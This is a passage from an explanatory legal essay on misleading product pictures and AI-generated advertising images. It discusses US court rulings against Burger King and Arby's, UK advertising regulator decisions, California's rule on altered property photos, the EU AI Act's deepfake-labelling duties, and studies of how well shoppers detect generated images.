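In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Roy Altman, let 19 customers proceed with claims against Burger King under the laws of 13 states. They alleged that its pictures made burgers look about 35 per cent larger than they were, with more than double the meat. They also alleged that the pictured burgers grew in 2017 while the real ones did not. Tushnet's *Burger King’s ads may have told a whopper about burger size* (2025) explains that this mattered a great deal to the ruling, because customers could have concluded that the company had enlarged the product. Claims Journal's *Burger King Must Face Lawsuit Over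 Whopper Ads* (2025) reports that Altman distinguished the McDonald's and Wendy's case because Burger King had allegedly overstated size "to a much greater degree". Burger King replied that the patties in its advertising are the ones it serves. The judge also noted that Arizona's law uses the least sophisticated reader as its standard instead of the reasonable consumer, much as the New York judges did for Rejuvenescence Cream in 1944.

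Arby's, a roast beef sandwich chain, lost most of its motion to dismiss in September 2025. According to Tushnet's *We have (less of) the meats* (2025), a federal court in New York found it plausible that reddish meat in the photographs led customers to expect rare beef, when Arby's served it fully cooked. The court also found it plausible that most of the pictured sandwiches appeared to hold at least twice the real amount of meat. It rejected the puffery defence because anyone can check whether the meat in a photograph was rare. The court did not extend its finding about quantity to the half-pound sandwiches, because their names stated the weight and the customer who sued did not allege that he got less.

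These rulings decided only which complaints could go forward, and none found that a picture had deceived anyone. The judges' reasoning is more consistent than their results. They allow flattering presentation, treat the quantity shown as a claim that can be checked, and read the picture together with the words around it.

McDonald's and Wendy's benefited from the defence that their photographs showed a real patty of the right weight. An AI-generated burger has no weight, so a company could defend the picture only by comparing it with what customers receive, which is also the better test for photographs.

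Generated pictures may also make class actions harder to bring. In November 2025 Judge Altman refused to certify a nationwide class against Burger King because, as Storyboard18 quotes him, each customer "will have seen a particular photo and received a specific burger". That objection would be stronger if a shop generated a new picture for every visitor, which would leave more of the enforcement to public authorities.

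### What British advertisers have to prove

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is the advertising industry's own regulator and applies codes written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes its rulings and can have advertisements withdrawn. The ASA has told marketers that the codes contain no rules specific to AI. Its 2026 guidance, as Lewis Silkin summarises it, applies the existing rules in full however an advertisement was made. There is no general duty to disclose the use of AI, but CAP expects advertisers to disclose it where not doing so could mislead, according to RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads*.

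On 25 March 2026 the ASA upheld 22 complaints about a Meta advertisement for a toy called WiggyDog. Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* describes a robotic puppy that wagged its tail and walked about in highly lifelike scenes, while a voice said it had fooled a neighbour who was a vet. The case resembles the 1961 Robot Commando case, except that software rather than a hidden knob created the false impression, and the ASA decided it without new doctrine.

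In its rulings on camera filters, the ASA separates ordinary enhancement from false product claims. An influencer, Elly Norris, posted a video about a tanning product using a filter named Perfect Tan, which darkened her skin, and the brand Skinny Tan reposted it. Skinny Tan said the video was a genuine customer review. The ASA explains in *Don't gloss over the facts* that viewers would expect a tan as deep as the one on screen. The National Law Review adds that the filter's effect was directly relevant to the product's claimed effect. A filter that whitened Norris's teeth would presumably have been acceptable, and the ASA's *The (mis)use of social media beauty filters when advertising cosmetic products* confirms that filters are not a problem in themselves.

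Ads can also mislead by showing the wrong product. The ASA ruled against a seller of the Airbrush 5-in-1, a hair-styling tool, because its videos showed people using other products. CAP's general advice, reposted by Ethical Marketing News, is that ads should usually show the item as customers will receive it. An AI-generated picture of a coat goes against that advice if it differs from the coat the customer receives.

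One practical advantage of the British system over Section 5 for AI pictures is that the advertiser has to produce the evidence. In a ruling on a trader called Henry's Boots, the ASA said it had seen no proof that "Henry" made the boots by hand or that the business was closing down, as its advertisements claimed. It did not have to establish who or what had made the boots. Osborne Clarke took the ruling as a sign that the regulator is watching AI-made advertising.

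The rule is even stricter for before-and-after pictures. Osborne Clarke reports that advertisers must be able to provide "signed and dated proof" that the pictures are genuine and unmanipulated, and that they show what consumers can probably expect. An AI-generated pair isn't genuine, so it fails however well the product works. For this one format, CAP has in effect made authenticity a fixed requirement, regardless of whether buyers would have minded a generated picture.

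### Altered photographs of homes

California's Assembly Bill 723, in force since 1 January 2026, requires estate agents who advertise a home with a digitally altered picture to disclose the alteration on or next to the picture and give a link or code to the original. The law covers pictures in which software has added, removed or changed things such as furniture, flooring, a lawn or the view from a window. It exempts common adjustments such as cropping, exposure and colour correction, as long as they do not change how the property appears.

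A real estate agent who adds a virtual sofa to a picture of an empty living room has probably not misled anyone about the house, but the statute still requires disclosure. An agent who deletes a power line from the view has made a false product claim, which would also violate older law. Because the statute covers both edits, officials don't have to decide whether each one is misleading. The statute also requires agents to supply the original picture, which is more useful than any label because buyers can see exactly what changed. The same requirement would work well for a coat that somebody has photographed, but a picture generated from a written description has no original to link to.

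### Marks and labels under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate transparency duties for companies that make image generators and businesses that use them. Under Article 50(2), the makers must mark their output so that software can recognise it, and provide a way to detect it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and generators already on the market had until 2 December. Small edits such as cropping or colour correction need no mark, but edits that change a picture's meaning by adding or removing objects do. An unrecorded live try-on may be exempt where marking is not technically feasible and users know the images are AI-generated.

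Shoppers don't see these marks, and the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve them. In consumer cases, they may be most useful as evidence. An authority could scan a shop's catalogue to find out which pictures a model produced, without asking for the company's files. Finding no marks would prove little, however, if the shop's software had removed them.

Article 50(4) requires the "deployer", the business that decides to use the generator, to label deepfakes visibly. In the Act, a deepfake is any AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. According to the guidelines that the European Commission published in July, objects include consumer goods, and an item qualifies if it could plausibly exist.

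Under the guidelines, an AI-generated picture is a deepfake if it can mislead people about a product's actual appearance, characteristics or use, for example by making the product look more appealing than in real life. A picture of a real car against a generated background is not a deepfake, as long as it is unlikely to mislead people about the car. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* calls this distinction particularly important for marketing businesses. The threshold for a deepfake is low, since most advertising pictures make products look more appealing than they are. A company that generates a picture of a burger probably has to label it, even though a photographer who gets the same look by propping up a real burger with toothpicks does not.

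It is harder to say whether a generated picture that matches the coat is likely to mislead. The guidelines define authenticity partly by how the content was made, so an accurate picture could still falsely appear authentic if shoppers take it for a photograph. But the examples all depend on whether viewers get a wrong idea of the product. Labelling the picture is the cautious choice, though a shop could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to.

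The European Commission states that labelling a picture under Article 50(4) does not make misleading advertising lawful. If a generated coat looks so much better than the real one that it would change people's decisions, the UCPD forbids the picture with or without a label. The label matters legally when the picture flatters the coat only slightly, or when the authority cannot show that the picture would have changed anyone's decision.

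#### Whose eyes count

The test in Article 50(1), on chatbots, is what would be obvious to an average member of the audience. The final guidelines confirm that Article 50(4) instead requires a deployer to take account of the diverse audience it can foresee. A false appearance to only part of that audience, such as children, older people or those who know little about AI, may be enough to meet this criterion. A footnote distinguishes the criterion from deception under the UCPD.

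If 90 per cent of a shop's visitors recognise a picture as generated and 10 per cent, mostly older customers, take it for a photograph, the shop has a good case for leaving the picture unlabelled under an average-person test, but probably none under Article 50(4). The two provisions differ less in practice, because the guidelines leave providers of public chatbots little room to rely on obviousness. Deployers need not consider people who see a picture only because others have passed it on.

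#### Who has to label

A company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and the agency must label the picture. A marketplace that only hosts the seller's listing has no duty to label the picture either. A shop that avoids Article 50(4) by using an agency in this way is still responsible for the picture under consumer law. Companies outside the EU are covered if they direct their advertisements there. For small firms the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, so a shop with sales of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

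AI-generated text is less likely to need a label than an AI-generated picture. A shop that uses a model to write "thick, warm wool" in a product description generally doesn't need to label the text, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A generated picture that makes the wool look just as thick may need a label.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The label must contain the letters "AI", be noticeable without a click, and normally sit on the picture itself. In a video, it must appear at the start, after any interruption, and at regular intervals where possible. The EU offers free icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified",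 because icons with a clear word did significantly better than those without one in user tests across several member states. Bird & Bird advises companies that do not sign to use the code as a baseline anyway and record where they depart from it.

Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional get lighter labelling rules, under which the label must not spoil the work. Advertisements will seldom qualify. The guidelines exclude a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product, and a realistic synthetic influencer who tests one. A cheese advertisement with talking mice needs no label, because nobody would mistake it for real.

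The code's drafters acknowledge that the label indicates a picture's origin, not whether people can trust it. People tend to confuse the two: Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made participants doubt true claims. Deployers need not label pictures they generated before 2 August 2026, so a shop may lawfully show one coat in an unlabelled picture from July and another in a labelled picture from September. Customers could reasonably conclude that the July picture is a photograph.

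### Whether shoppers can tell, and whether they care

Jochen Hartmann, Yannick Exner and Samuel Domdey (2025) used seven image models to produce 10,320 marketing pictures from 2,400 human-made ones, and collected 254,400 ratings. Generated pictures could score higher than the human-made ones on quality, aesthetics and even realism. In a field test with more than 173,000 impressions, a generated banner got up to 50 per cent more clicks than a human-made one. In another 2025 study, by Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft, some 12,500 people playing an online game tried to tell real images from generated ones and were right 62 per cent of the time. Shoppers, unlike those players, are not looking for fakes, and image models have since improved.

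Neither study used shop listings or tested whether viewers had formed a wrong idea of a product. They do suggest that a careful shopper will not often spot a good generated picture by looking at it. But she may not assume it is a photograph. She may have no view on how it was made, just as people may have no view on who carved an unmarked souvenir.

There is less evidence on whether knowing that a picture is AI-generated changes what people buy. Mishcon de Reya's *Advertising 'before and after' pictures* (2025) cites a global survey in which 69 per cent of consumers were concerned about fake images in marketing, but survey concern is a poor guide to purchases, as Kraft's cheese research showed. The field test of disclosed AI advertisements described earlier measured behaviour, but it compared them with human-made ones, so the advertisements differed in both label and picture.

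Shoppers may object to generated pictures in themselves or doubt their accuracy, and a shop or a regulator could separate these effects by keeping the picture constant. Suppose three groups of 10,000 visitors see the same generated picture of a coat, and the picture matches the coat. The first group reads nothing about the picture's origin, the second reads that it is computer-generated, and the third reads that it is computer-generated and that staff have checked it against the coat. If 600, 420 and 590 people buy the coat, respectively, the disclosure reduced sales almost entirely because shoppers took it as a warning about accuracy.

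*Colgate-Palmolive* is precedent against the argument the shop would make from those figures, that it did no harm because its picture was accurate. The Court in that case repeated an earlier ruling that the public is entitled to get what it chooses, even if it chooses out of caprice or ignorance. The 180 lost sales are good evidence that the picture's origin mattered to buyers. The regulator would still have to show that visitors who were not told how the picture was made assumed it was a photograph. If the second group had bought 595 coats, there would be no case under Section 5, and only a statute such as Article 50(4) could require the shop to disclose how it made the picture.
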